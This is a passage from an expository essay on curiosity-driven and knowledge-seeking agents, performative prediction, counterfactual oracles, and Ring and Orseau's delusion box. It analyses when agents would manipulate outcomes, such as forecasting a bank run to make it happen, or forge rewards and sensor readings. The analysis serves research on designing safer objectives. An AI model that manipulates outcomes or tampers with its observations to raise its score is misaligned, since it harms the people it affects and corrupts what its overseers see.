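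Researchers have since tried to correct for noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) has the agent predict both what it will see and how large its error will be, and rewards only the error beyond the predicted amount. For the screen with eight patterns, the error is 3 bits and the agent soon learns to expect 3 bits, so the screen earns no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their error, reviving a 1991 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation* (Hugessen and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which it can influence. It avoids surprise in chaotic environments and seeks it in dull ones. All three methods are learned approximations, and an agent that estimates the noise poorly can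 still get stuck.

### Agents that seek knowledge

The exact version of this repair comes from theory. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau was responding to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable environment and maximizes its expected reward across them. Unlike AIXI, a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need anyone to supply rewards. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) adds that knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen which environments the agent considers and what probability it initially assigns to each.

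The agent gives each possible environment ν a weight w(ν), its probability that ν is the real one. Its prediction for the next percept e, meaning everything it receives at one step, is the weighted mixture

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

and it revises the weights by Bayes' rule. Orseau's first agents seek percepts to which the mixture gives a low probability. One of them, the Shannon agent, has the utility −log₂ ξ(e), which is surprise as defined above. Another, the Square agent, has the utility −ξ(e). Both are entropy-seeking agents, since the Shannon agent's expected utility is exactly the entropy of ξ and the Square agent's behaves much like it.

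Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. The utility of their information-seeking agent is

H(w) − H(w given e)

where H(w) is the entropy of the weights. The question is fixed: which environment is this? The expected gain works out as

Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ)

so the agent looks for actions on which the environments it still considers possible disagree with their average. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes this goal and active inference, the theory of action built on free energy, in a single notation.

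One identity explains how the two kinds of agent differ:

H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

On average, surprise equals information plus noise. For the robot's thermometer, the expected surprise of 0.925 bits consists of 0.456 bits of information about the store and 0.469 bits of noise from the thermometer's errors. The entropy-seeking agent is rewarded for both amounts, while the information-seeking agent is rewarded only for the information. If every possible environment is deterministic, the noise term is zero and the two goals coincide.

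Suppose both agents think two environments are equally likely, and the environments differ only in whether a closed box is full or empty. Each agent can open the box or watch the screen with its eight patterns. Opening the box is worth 1 bit to either agent. Watching the screen is worth 3 bits to the entropy-seeking agent, so it watches the screen. The screen is worth nothing to the information-seeking agent, because both environments give the same probabilities for the patterns, so that agent opens the box. Once the box is open, it is worth nothing more to either agent, but the screen remains worth 3 bits a second to the entropy-seeking agent forever.

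Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, found that an entropy-seeking agent can prefer a useless action to an informative one even without a noisy screen, if environments can end. In their example, the informative action has a 0.1 chance of producing a percept that reveals which of two environments is real. The useless action has a 0.5 chance of producing a percept that is the same in both. If no percept is produced, the environment ends. Without correcting for the missing probability, the informative action scores 0.432 and the useless one 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes the problem, because the useless action then has only one possible result and therefore no entropy.

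Both agents plan over whole sequences of future percepts, so an information-seeking agent will cross a dull corridor to reach an unexplored room. Orseau and colleagues showed that, for the same reason, it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn. Leike and Hutter report that in deterministic computable environments both kinds of agent eventually do as well by their own standards as the best possible policy. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which reward-seeking agents generally don't. But no agent can rule out every false hypothesis. Aslanides gives the example that emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards, which no observation made before Tuesday can refute.

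### Noise in a small maze

Aslanides built small working versions of these agents and tested them in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stands on it, and otherwise looks like any empty tile. The agent sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls, and it plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures. Aslanides measured what share of the reachable tiles the agent had visited after 200 steps.

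In one experiment, a tile next to the starting position produced random percepts. The Shannon and Square agents stayed with it and did not explore. The information-seeking agent ignored it and explored as usual.

A second set of experiments had no such tile, so the dispenser was the only source of noise. Each agent worked with one of two models. Under the narrow model, it knew the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was. Under the broad model, it was unsure about every tile separately. These are the average percentages of the maze explored over 50 runs, with standard deviations:

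| Agent | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square (entropy-seeking) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon (entropy-seeking) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

Under the narrow model, an agent that finds the dispenser has learned the only thing it was uncertain about. The entropy-seeking agents then stay on the dispenser, because its irregular payments are the only thing they still can't predict. The information-seeking agent can learn nothing more from any action, so it wanders at random. Aslanides attributes part of its lead under this model to the wandering, which has nothing to do with curiosity. Under the broad model, finding the dispenser tells the agent nothing about the other tiles, so it keeps exploring. The broad model raised the information-seeking agent's score by about 22 points, roughly twice its lead over the entropy-seeking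 agents under the narrow model.

Only part of the Shannon agent's poor score under the broad model is due to its goal. The planner requires a maximum utility, but −log₂ ξ(e) has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to pick one. He thinks this is why the Shannon agent scored lower than the Square agent, whose utility has a limit. The gap of about 12 points between the Square and information-seeking agents is the fairer measure of how much seeking entropy lowers the score.

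Few designers want an agent that only explores. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) also describes Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which pursues reward until the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and then explores for a while. Unlike AIXI, which can stop exploring too soon, BayesExp eventually comes close to the best possible performance on average in any environment of the kind it considers.

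Aslanides also found, unexpectedly, that the two entropy-seeking agents earned more reward in the maze than an agent that maximized expected reward, when all three used the narrow model and the same planner. The only noisy tile was also the only rewarding one, so an agent stuck on noise was in the best place to collect reward. He considered whether the planner had a bug, or whether noise is easier than reward for a sampling planner to find, but he thought neither likely and left the question open.

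## Beliefs that alter the facts they are about

Sometimes a belief changes the fact it is about without any separate act, whereas an agent that runs a cooler changes the temperature by acting and then updates its belief. A speaker who expects to stumble is more likely to stumble, and a bank can fail because its customers have read that it may fail. In such cases, the agent cannot first find out how likely the event is and then adopt that probability as its belief, because changing the belief changes the probability.

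Let x be the agent's credence in an event, meaning the probability it assigns to it, and let f(x) be the chance of the event if the agent has that credence. A credence is a fixed point if

f(x) = x

so that it is still correct once its own influence has been counted. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives two simple cases in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Here f(x) = x for every x, so every credence is a fixed point. Alice is hoping for a promotion from an insecure boss who dislikes confident people, and her chance of getting it is 1 − x. The only fixed point is 0.5. If she is 90% sure of the promotion, her chance is 10%.

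A fixed point is not always the most accurate credence an agent could have. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, which is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split its expected value into two parts:

expected squared error = (x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x))

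Expected error has two parts, the misfit between the credence and the chance and the unpredictability of the event, which is greatest when the chance is 0.5 and zero when the chance is 0 or 1. Normally an agent can reduce only the misfit. Bob's misfit is always zero because his chance of making the leap equals his credence that he will make it, but his expected error is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at a credence of 0 or 1. If he wants only to be accurate, he should be certain that he will make the leap or certain that he will fall, and accuracy gives him no reason to prefer making it.

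For a single event, a fixed point always exists if f has no jumps. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. If f has a jump, the graph can pass from above the line to below it without meeting it. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 0.5. Distancing is certain to keep cases low, and without it many cases are certain. Any forecast above 0.5 therefore makes the probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast can be correct.

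### The garden of epistemic imps

Greaves's best-known case involves several beliefs at once. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play.

Emily needs a credence about the visible child and one about each of the ten others. Suppose that she knows the set-up and always matches her credences about the ten to their actual chance of coming out. Her expected squared errors are then:

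| Credence in the visible child | Error about that child | Chance that each hidden child comes out | Expected error about the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1. This leads to an uncomfortable argument:

1. An agent should have whatever beliefs best promote its aim in believing.
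2. That aim is accuracy, added up over all the agent's beliefs.
3. Emily's total expected error is lowest if she is certain that there is no child in front of her.
4. So Emily should be certain that there is no child in front of her, although she can see one.

The *Counterfactualism Handout*, a set of notes on a related view, uses the name "epistemic bribe" for believing an obvious falsehood because this would cause enough true beliefs. With n hidden children, the penalty is n/4 for believing the truth and 1 for denying it. Emily should therefore believe the truth if there are three hidden children and take the bribe if there are five or more. With four, every credence about the visible child has the same penalty.

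Emily's best credence also depends on how error is measured. The logarithmic score, used earlier for successful prediction, gives an infinite penalty to an agent that assigns probability 0 to something true. Under that score, Emily should not go to 0, but she would still do best with a credence of only about 0.06 that the child she is looking at is there. Her expected penalty would be about 6 bits, compared with 10 bits for believing the truth.

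### Choosing a belief and judging it

Selim Berker, who published two papers on this kind of trade-off in 2013, rejects the addition in step 2. Critics of utilitarianism object that it lets small benefits to many people outweigh a large harm to one, as if they were all one person. Berker objects similarly to trade-offs between propositions. In his view, whether Emily should believe in this child doesn't depend on whether she would then be right about ten others.

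Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein keep the idea that accuracy makes beliefs good, but distinguish adopting a belief from having it. We judge acts by their effects, because the point of acting is to make the world fit our aims. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so we should judge it against the world as it is. On this view, Emily might have reason to take a pill that gave her the false belief, just as a historian might risk a few errors to get access to a better archive, but the belief would still be irrational.

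Judging a belief by its fit means comparing possible credences while holding the facts constant. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and all eleven children are now outside. With those facts fixed, a credence of 1 that the visible child is there would reduce her total error from 1 to 0, so her present belief fails the test by her own evidence. If she instead believes the truth, each hidden child has a 0.5 chance of coming outside, and no other credences would fit better. Only the truthful beliefs are a fixed point in this case, and the bribe is an incentive to abandon them.

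Philosophers were already using this test, often without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes arguments that use the methods of decision theory to show what rationality requires of beliefs. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, explains that these arguments treat closeness to the truth as the value that a believer pursues. They are meant to show, for example, that credences should obey the laws of probability and that agents should update by Bayes' rule. But the usual calculation compares credences while holding the probabilities of the facts constant. Carr (2019) argues that the arguments succeed only with a decision theory that is not consequentialist, which means giving up step 1. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, likewise think that philosophers have confused two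 projects under the name "epistemic decision theory", and argue that Propriety, a nearly universal assumption in the field, cannot be true of one of them.

I think the distinction between acts and states deals with the imps, but it doesn't settle other cases. Every credence Bob could have about his leap passes the test of fit, so he cannot use the test to choose one. In the simplified epidemic, no forecast passes it. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory gave sensible answers in most of her puzzle cases, but that no theory she considered matched our intuitions in all of them.

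A person can't decide to stop believing in a child she can see, but a computer program can report any number its designers allow. If they program it to minimize its expected error, they are programming it to choose reports by their effects.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also affect traffic, and share price forecasts affect trading.

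They distinguish two things a designer could want from a predictive model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ for its loss, or penalty for error. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data that it brings about:

θ_stable minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_stable)

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would bring about:

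θ_optimal minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

We test a model for stability by comparing it with other models on the same data, just as the test of fit holds the data constant when comparing beliefs. When we test for optimality, we let the data change with the model, as Emily does when she takes the bribe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, compares the set-up to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and others respond.

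Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with only one kind of coin, the chance of heads is 0.45 + 0.3x, where x is the forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know about this influence might say 0.6.

| Forecast | Chance of heads | Misfit | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.0009 | 0.2331 | 0.2340 |
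| 0.643 (stable) | 0.643 | 0 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |
| 0.750 (optimal) | 0.675 | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.2250 |

The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads by 7.5 percentage points. It pushes the coin further from 0.5, which makes the coin easier to predict, and this gain is larger than the penalty for being wrong. In general, the stable forecast differs from 0.5 by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway (0.1 here) and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence (0.3 here).

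A company can find the stable forecast without knowing how its forecasts affect the coin. It measures how often the coin lands heads under the current forecast, uses that frequency as its next forecast, and repeats. If the first forecast is 0.6, the next is 0.63, then 0.639, and the forecasts settle at 0.643. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges quickly if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the model changes the data only a little. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

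They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions, with the distance depending on the strength of the influence. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model can have a much higher loss than the optimal one, and they develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Whether the optimum is desirable depends on what the loss measures. A bank has good reason to minimize its loss if that is the money it loses on its loans. But if the loss measures only forecasting error, the optimal forecast in the table is a false statement that makes the coin easier to predict.

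### Scores that reward inaccurate forecasts

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if an honest forecast has the highest expected score whenever the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Negative squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked what happens when the forecast does affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, because a fixed point matches what the forecaster believes after making the forecast.

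Provably, no strictly proper scoring rule always rewards honesty when a forecast influences the event it predicts. For every such rule, there is a situation with exactly one fixed point (a forecast that equals the chance it brings about) in which some other forecast scores higher. This can happen even when the forecast's influence is damped, so that changing the forecast by 10 percentage points changes the chance by fewer than 10.

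Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast's effect varies smoothly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. Under squared error, moving the coin forecast from its fixed point of 0.643 to 0.653 raises the misfit from 0 to only 0.00005, because the misfit is a square, but lowers the unpredictability by about 0.0009. Near a fixed point, a small move in one of the two directions usually lowers the unpredictability by more than it raises the misfit. Alice's promotion is an exception because her fixed point is exactly 0.5, where a small change in the chance has almost no effect on how predictable the event is.

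The incentive can be much stronger when there are several fixed points. In another of their examples, a newspaper's program forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.1 or 0.9 the expected squared error is 0.09. But if the program announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. A program that cares only about its accuracy should therefore forecast the bank's collapse, even though it could truthfully have forecast a 10% chance and left the bank probably safe.

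Retraining works differently in the same bank example. If the forecast starts at 0.5, the chance of a run is 0.476, and repeated retraining lowers the forecast to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the chance is 0.718, and the forecast rises to 0.9. The forecast ends up accurate in both cases, and nothing in the procedure aims at a run, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Oesterheld and colleagues think such procedures could be safer because accidents such as the starting point, rather than what would improve the score, determine which fixed point is reached. They obtain a similar result for prediction markets, where prices end up close to fixed points if each trader is small.

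Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random situations with five possible outcomes and linear influence, and solved 948 of them for squared error. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. This is a toy model, and nobody knows how well its random situations represent real forecasts.

With only two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by using a special scoring rule, but the stakes become extremely uneven. If changing the forecast changes the outcome's probability by the same amount, and the designer tolerates an error of 0.01, one such rule penalizes misreporting about 130,000 times more heavily near 2/3 than near 1/2. Any rule with this accuracy provably has very uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative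 Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with two outcomes and audits.

### Would a trained predictor do this?

These results describe a forecaster that already chooses its reports to get the best score. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores whether training would produce such a forecaster, using a story about a machine built to make accurate predictions. The worry is that the machine might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, since a prediction that makes itself true is accurate.

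John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that this would not happen by default, because a learning program has no special awareness of itself and treats data about itself like any other data. It would have no reason to consider what its own predictions would cause. He offered $100 for a clear explanation of how such a program could still go wrong. His next essay in the series is called *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*.

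The bank example supports both points. Retraining led to a forecast of 0.9 and a probable run without any program having a model of itself. But retraining did not favour the run over the alternative, because each round compared forecasts with outcomes that had already happened. Changing the forecast could not alter those outcomes, so training did not reward influencing them.

Other ways of training do reward influence. Suppose a company publishes the forecasts of many different programs, each about a different bank, and keeps the programs with the lowest error. A program that always announces that a run is certain will have an average error of 0.054, while an honest one that always forecasts a 10% chance will have an error of 0.09, so the company will keep the program that ruins banks. That program need not understand its influence, because the company selects programs only by their error.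 Whether a predictor is self-aware therefore matters less than whether its training compares forecasts on the same outcomes or on the outcomes that each forecast caused.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the influence altogether. He and Xavier O'Rorke describe the idea in *Good and safe uses of AI oracles* (2017), where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle works as follows:

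1. The oracle writes down its answer, and a random device decides whether anyone may read it.
2. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, the device hides the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
3. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle gets a fixed score whatever it said.

The answer affects the score only if nobody reads it, and in that case it can't influence the outcome through readers. The chance f(x) is then the same for every x, so an ordinary proper scoring rule again rewards honesty. The newspaper's program could no longer improve its score by frightening the bank's customers.

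The main drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody has read its answer. If the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads while the forecast stays hidden, the oracle forecasts 0.6, but the chance becomes 0.63 once people read the forecast. In the epidemic, the oracle would correctly predict that there would be many cases if nobody gave a warning. This helps policymakers decide whether to act, but it gives the wrong number to someone who wants to know how many hospital beds will be needed after policymakers act.

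The operators must also ask about 10,000 questions to score 100 answers, and they have to manage without those 100 because the device hides them. The scheme works only for questions whose outcomes a machine can check without human readers. The operators must score each question separately, because an oracle that aims for a high total over many questions may use an answer that people read today to make tomorrow's hidden question easier.

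### Forecasting each possible response

Boeken and colleagues take another approach, which lets people read the forecast. The forecaster predicts what would happen under each possible response. In the epidemic, the forecaster predicts that cases will be high without social distancing and low with it. If the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing, both predictions stay correct whatever the policymakers decide. A correct forecast therefore exists, although none did when the forecaster had to give a single number.

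A forecaster can still score worse by being honest. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker wants to choose whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the forecaster says so, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely says that A has only a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected error is about 0.19. Because the decision-maker never tries A, the lie goes undiscovered. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people respond to forecasts, ordinary scoring rules cannot reliably reward even correct forecasts about the action that people take.

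One solution is to reward the forecaster for the success itself and add a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose success is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error). The honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while the dishonest one expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.41. This works if the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference between the actions' chances of success. But the forecaster now has an environment-based goal, so it has a reason to use any other means it has of affecting whether the action succeeds.

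Hudson (2025), whose work Boeken and colleagues discuss, has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A forecaster that makes the world easier to predict then helps its rivals as much as itself.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the misfit. If a forecaster says x and the event then happens in a fraction p of n similar cases, the penalty is

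(p − x)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

The subtraction removes the error due to chance, so the average penalty equals the misfit. For the coin, the average penalty is 0 for the stable forecast of 0.643 and 0.0056 for the previously optimal 0.75. The forecaster no longer gains by making the coin more predictable.

This requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and a single bank provides only one. Even with enough banks, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both have an average penalty of 0, so the forecaster would have no incentive to cause or avoid a run.

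## Changing what the sensors report

If designers score a program on its forecasts, the program can lower its error by changing the event, as when a forecast of certain collapse caused the bank to collapse. The program could also leave the bank alone and forge the news it later receives, so that its forecast matches everything it sees.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of agent would change their own observations if they could. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that rewrites observations before they reach the agent. The agent writes the box's instructions.

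### A box that the agent programs

Ring and Orseau's agents are versions of Hutter's AIXI. Each possible environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations, and the agent starts with a prior probability for each program. For a history h, ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that would have produced it. This total falls as observations rule programs out.

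The agent takes the action with the highest value, which it works out from two equations:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The first equation gives the value of taking action a after history h, averaged over the observations that might follow. The second gives the value of a history, which is its utility u(h) times a weight w, plus the value of the best next action. The weight depends on the present time t and the history's length |h|, so it determines how much the agent values the near and the distant future. The agents in the paper differ only in u and w.

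To add the box, Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and the box. Each action now has two parts, a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. If the inner environment puts out oₑ, the agent receives

o = d(oₑ)

At first, d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace d with any other program, including one that ignores the inner environment. The agent does not initially know that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box as probable as their arguments require.

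They reach these verdicts on four agents:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Which future steps count | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, equally | forges the reward |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, but each counts half as much as the one before | forges observations that meet the goal |
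| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally | makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the one m steps ahead | does not use it consistently |

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs.

### The four arguments

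A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists but the agent does not use it.

1. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if not. Trying is therefore worth at least P.
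2. If the agent does not try, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if not. This is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P).
3. The agent will therefore use the box once P > P × r̄ + 1 − P, which simplifies to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it yields 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, because the agent then gains less by forging the reward if the box exists. Both figures are upper limits, since step 2 assumes that honest work yields the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. If honest work instead yields r̄ whether or not the box exists, the agent will use the box once P exceeds r̄, so the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.9.

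Aslanides built this case into one of his simulated mazes. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest number the software can safely handle. No other reward in the maze is nearly that large, so going to that tile is the rational choice for an agent that maximizes reward.

The goal-seeking agent's goal depends only on its observations, so it can achieve the goal by forging them. Suppose one forged observation is enough and the agent believes forging it will work with probability P, while achieving the goal honestly takes five actions. Each action halves the value of success, so forging is worth at least P/2 and achieving the goal honestly is worth at most 1/32. The agent therefore forges the observation if P is greater than 1/16.

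This threshold is so low because the agent is very impatient. If each step reduced the value of success by only 1%, the threshold would be 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Both thresholds assume that a failed forgery is worth nothing. If the agent could still take the five honest actions after failing, it would lose only one step by trying, and the threshold would be about 0.20 even with the 1% discount.

Ring and Orseau analyze the prediction-seeking agent by counting its mistakes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments that the agent still considers possible, measured by their probability. The agent therefore makes about log₂(1/p) mistakes before it can predict an environment with prior probability p well. Suppose that all the environments with a box have a total prior of 1 in 1,000, and that the true environment is one of these and has a prior of 1 in a trillion. After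 about 10 mistakes the agent is convinced that it has a box, but it would need about 40 to learn how the inner environment works. It can avoid the other 30 by programming the box to show the same thing forever, which in effect puts it in a dark room.

Of the three agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent can still observe the world, because it forges only its reward and receives the rest of each observation unchanged. The other two have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare both kinds of behaviour to human drug use and find the blinded agents' behaviour more similar to it.

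The knowledge-seeking agent wants ρ(h) to be as small as possible, which means ruling out as many environments as it can. If it programs the box to show "cold" forever, every environment with a box will produce "cold". The observations then rule out none of these environments, and ρ(h) can never fall below their total prior of 1 in 1,000. If the agent lets real observations through, ρ(h) can fall towards 1 in a trillion, so the agent has a reason to keep the box from interfering.

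Ring and Orseau give this argument only for an "optimal" variant of the agent, which already knows the true environment when it plans. This variant still scores histories using the prior of an agent that doesn't know the environment, so it chooses the observations that would teach such an agent most. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly but do not show that it does.

The verdict also depends on whether the box can produce random observations, and Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) restricts it to boxes that cannot. A box that tossed a fair coin at every step would halve ρ(h) each time, so an agent with the utility −ρ(h) could do as well with the coin as with the world. The same weakness kept entropy-seeking agents in front of the noisy screen. An agent rewarded for information about which environment is real would gain nothing from the coin.

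Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that such an agent's utility function is very specialized and that the agent might still do harm in pursuit of knowledge, for example by taking resources from people. He wants a remedy that works for agents with other goals.

### Jamming the thermometer

In the cold store, forging an observation means jamming the thermometer so that it always shows "cold". Whether this helps the robot depends on whether its goal is about the reading or its own belief.

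If the goal is a "cold" reading, jamming works perfectly. A working thermometer will show "cold" with probability 0.66, and a jammed one is certain to. But suppose the goal is to be certain whether the store is cold, and the robot remembers that it jammed the thermometer. It knows that a jammed thermometer shows "cold" in a cold store and in a warm one. By Bayes' rule, its belief after the reading is

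0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

which is what it was before. The robot has gained nothing, and has lost an instrument that would have reduced its uncertainty.

The robot may not know whether the jamming worked. The middle row below assumes that it works half the time:

| Thermometer | Chance of a "cold" reading | Belief in "cold" after that reading | Expected entropy after one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
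| Working | 0.66 | 0.955 | 0.425 bits |
| Jammed with probability 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.801 | 0.722 bits |
| Jammed for certain | 1 | 0.7 | 0.881 bits |

The more likely the robot is to get its "cold" reading by tampering, the less that reading changes its belief. In the middle row, a "warm" reading would show that the jamming had failed, and the belief would drop to 0.206 as usual. The average belief is 0.7 in every row.

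All of this requires the robot's update to account for the jamming. Suppose instead that the update always treats the thermometer as right 9 times in 10. After the jamming, the first "cold" reading raises the belief to 0.955 and the second to 0.995, although the readings carry no information about the store. A robot that planned with the same faulty model would have no reason to jam the thermometer, since the model predicts the same readings either way. But a robot that learned by trial and error could discover that jamming the thermometer raises its certainty score, without knowing why. A belief-based goal therefore removes the incentive to forge readings only if the agent interprets them correctly after its own interference.

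Even with correct updating, some belief-based goals give the robot a reason to block its sensors. Jamming a sensor leaves the robot as ignorant as if it had never looked, and some of the earlier scores favour ignorance. If readings arrive whether the robot wants them or not, a robot scored by √b would jam the thermometer, and so would one that must be at least 60% sure that the store is cold. Covering the display would have the same effect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) counts both falsifying a report and hiding an observation as tampering with an agent's input.

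### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard had set out his remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history, and its utility function then scores the states in that model instead of the observations. If q is the learned model and z is a possible sequence of hidden states in it, the utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ P(z given h, q) × u(h, z)

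summed over the possible sequences z. This extends V(b) from single states to sequences, so the goal is still about the environment. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight while he writes. He judges that they are happy from his picture of the house, and he avoids delusions that would make the picture wrong.

He gives two small examples, both with a built-in delusion box. The first environment's state has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At every step, v takes the old value of r, and r takes the old value of s. The new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, but one time in a hundred this result is flipped. The agent observes s and v but not r, and scores 1 whenever it correctly names the current value of r. It can also switch on the box and choose what its two observations show.

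Before it can pursue this goal, the agent has to discover that r exists. During a training period, it follows a different utility function that makes it explore. Hibbard suggests that this could be the utility function of the knowledge-seeking agent. The agent's observations usually follow a seven-step cycle, which two true-or-false variables cannot produce alone because they have only four combinations. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if the box had stayed off, so something outside the observations must have tracked the position in the cycle. The agent therefore learns a model with a third variable, and the instruction to name "the variable that is not observed" now refers to that variable.

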